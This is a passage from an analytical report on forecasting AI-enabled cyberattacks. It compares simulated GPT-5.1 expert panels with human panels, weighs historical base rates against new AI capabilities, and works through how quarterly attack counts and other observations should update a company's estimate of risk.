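The panels were much worse at judging how wrong their estimates might be. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. On one test, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasting attacks by next year's AI is difficult for the same reason, since that AI may be better than any the forecasters have seen, and their forecasts can't be checked against a known answer when they make them.

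Lorenz and Fritz also repeated earlier studies with human experts. In one, about whether AI would help someone develop malicious software, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The panels agreed least on open-ended counts and on forecasts far into the future. In the ransomware study, part of the gap came from an ambiguous question, and the panels gave consistent answers once the researchers clarified it.

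This is good evidence that a simulated panel can cheaply approximate what a human panel would say, and can reveal a badly worded question before anyone spends months on it. It doesn't show that the humans are right, because both groups have learned from many of the same reports and may share the same mistakes. The Swedish experts who estimated the success of attacks in 2010 agreed fairly well but were inaccurate. Five simulated experts also don't provide five independent opinions, since replacing the specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the average estimates by only two or three points.

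Predicting a test score is also far easier than predicting crimes, which depend on what criminals and defenders choose to do. Lorenz and Fritz suggest comparing estimates with the results of controlled attack exercises or with several years of incidents. Until somebody does, a simulated panel's estimate belongs at step 4 of the procedure as one possible multiplier, with a much wider range than the panel gives.

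### Whether the old base rates still apply

One argument for heavily discounting alarms is that they have often been wrong. Forecasters expected a catastrophic attack because of the Iraq war, then because of insecure devices, then because of the invasion of Ukraine. Each forecast had a plausible reason behind it, so a plausible reason involving AI is only weak evidence. The AI-run attacks known so far have also done modest damage, and the recent rise that the NCSC reported involved old weaknesses that ordinary precautions still protect against.

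People who think AI makes the old base rates unreliable reply that those forecasts failed partly because skilled attackers were scarce, and that models able to take over Zero Energy unaided make that skill much easier to obtain. Kaspersky expects safeguards at AI companies to have little effect on attackers, who can often run open models on consumer hardware. Forecasters' main error in their measurable predictions about AI and hacking, which covered Cybench scores and the number of published flaws, was guessing too low.

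Manky's article gives a reason to doubt that cheap AI capability will lead directly to more crime. Criminals will adopt AI services only if they produce useful results at an attractive price, and advertised services don't always work reliably. JadePuffer's operator, for example, left the victim no way to pay. But this only slows adoption, and it will do so less as the models improve.

Both arguments are partly right because they concern different forecasts. The record of false alarms is mostly about rare disasters, and it justifies heavily discounting new predictions of them. It is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary companies will suffer ordinary attacks, where AI lowers the cost of methods that already work. For those attacks, it is better to treat the past rate as the low end of the range than as the best estimate.

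### What should change a reader's mind

The manufacturer's 200 similar companies should suffer about five serious attacks a quarter at the old rate and 15 at the tripled rate. Suppose it starts with a one-in-three chance that the rate has tripled, which makes the $3 million precaution a toss-up. One quarter's count could settle the matter:

| Attacks in the quarter | Chance that the rate has tripled | Value of the precaution |
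|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | $2.0 million |
| 9 | 31% | $2.9 million |
| 12 | 92% | $4.9 million |

By contrast, a year without an attack on the manufacturer itself would lower the chance only from 33% to 29%, so an executive who says "we've been fine so far" is offering almost no evidence.

The table assumes the attacks are independent. If six of the 12 came from a single break-in at a shared supplier, and the manufacturer counts those six as one event, it has seen seven events and the chance drops from 92% to about 5%. The manufacturer should group attacks the same way when it calculates the base rate. Late reports and new reporting laws can also distort the count, so figures from an insurer with stable rules would be better than a public list.

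Other observations bear on how much damage to expect:

| Observation | Which way it should move the reader |
|---|---|
| Insurers' serious claims per thousand customers rise for several quarters | Towards a higher base rate |
| Companies with good defences start to suffer as often as those without | Towards a higher base rate, and less faith in existing precautions |
| AI agents still succeed in tests against an alert security team | Towards a higher base rate, but less strongly than real attacks would |
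| Investigators find many AI agent attacks, but serious claims stay flat | Towards the old rate, since AI is mostly replacing other methods |
| Cheap, capable models circulate for two years and losses follow their earlier trend | Towards the old rate |

Another AI record on a hacking test should change a reader's view of a forecast very little, because almost everyone already expects AI to improve. Counts of exposed systems should also change it very little. For example, TrendAI found more than 23,000 installations of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, open to the internet. Such counts show where attackers could go, and a company with an exposed installation should secure it at once, regardless of the forecasts for 2027.
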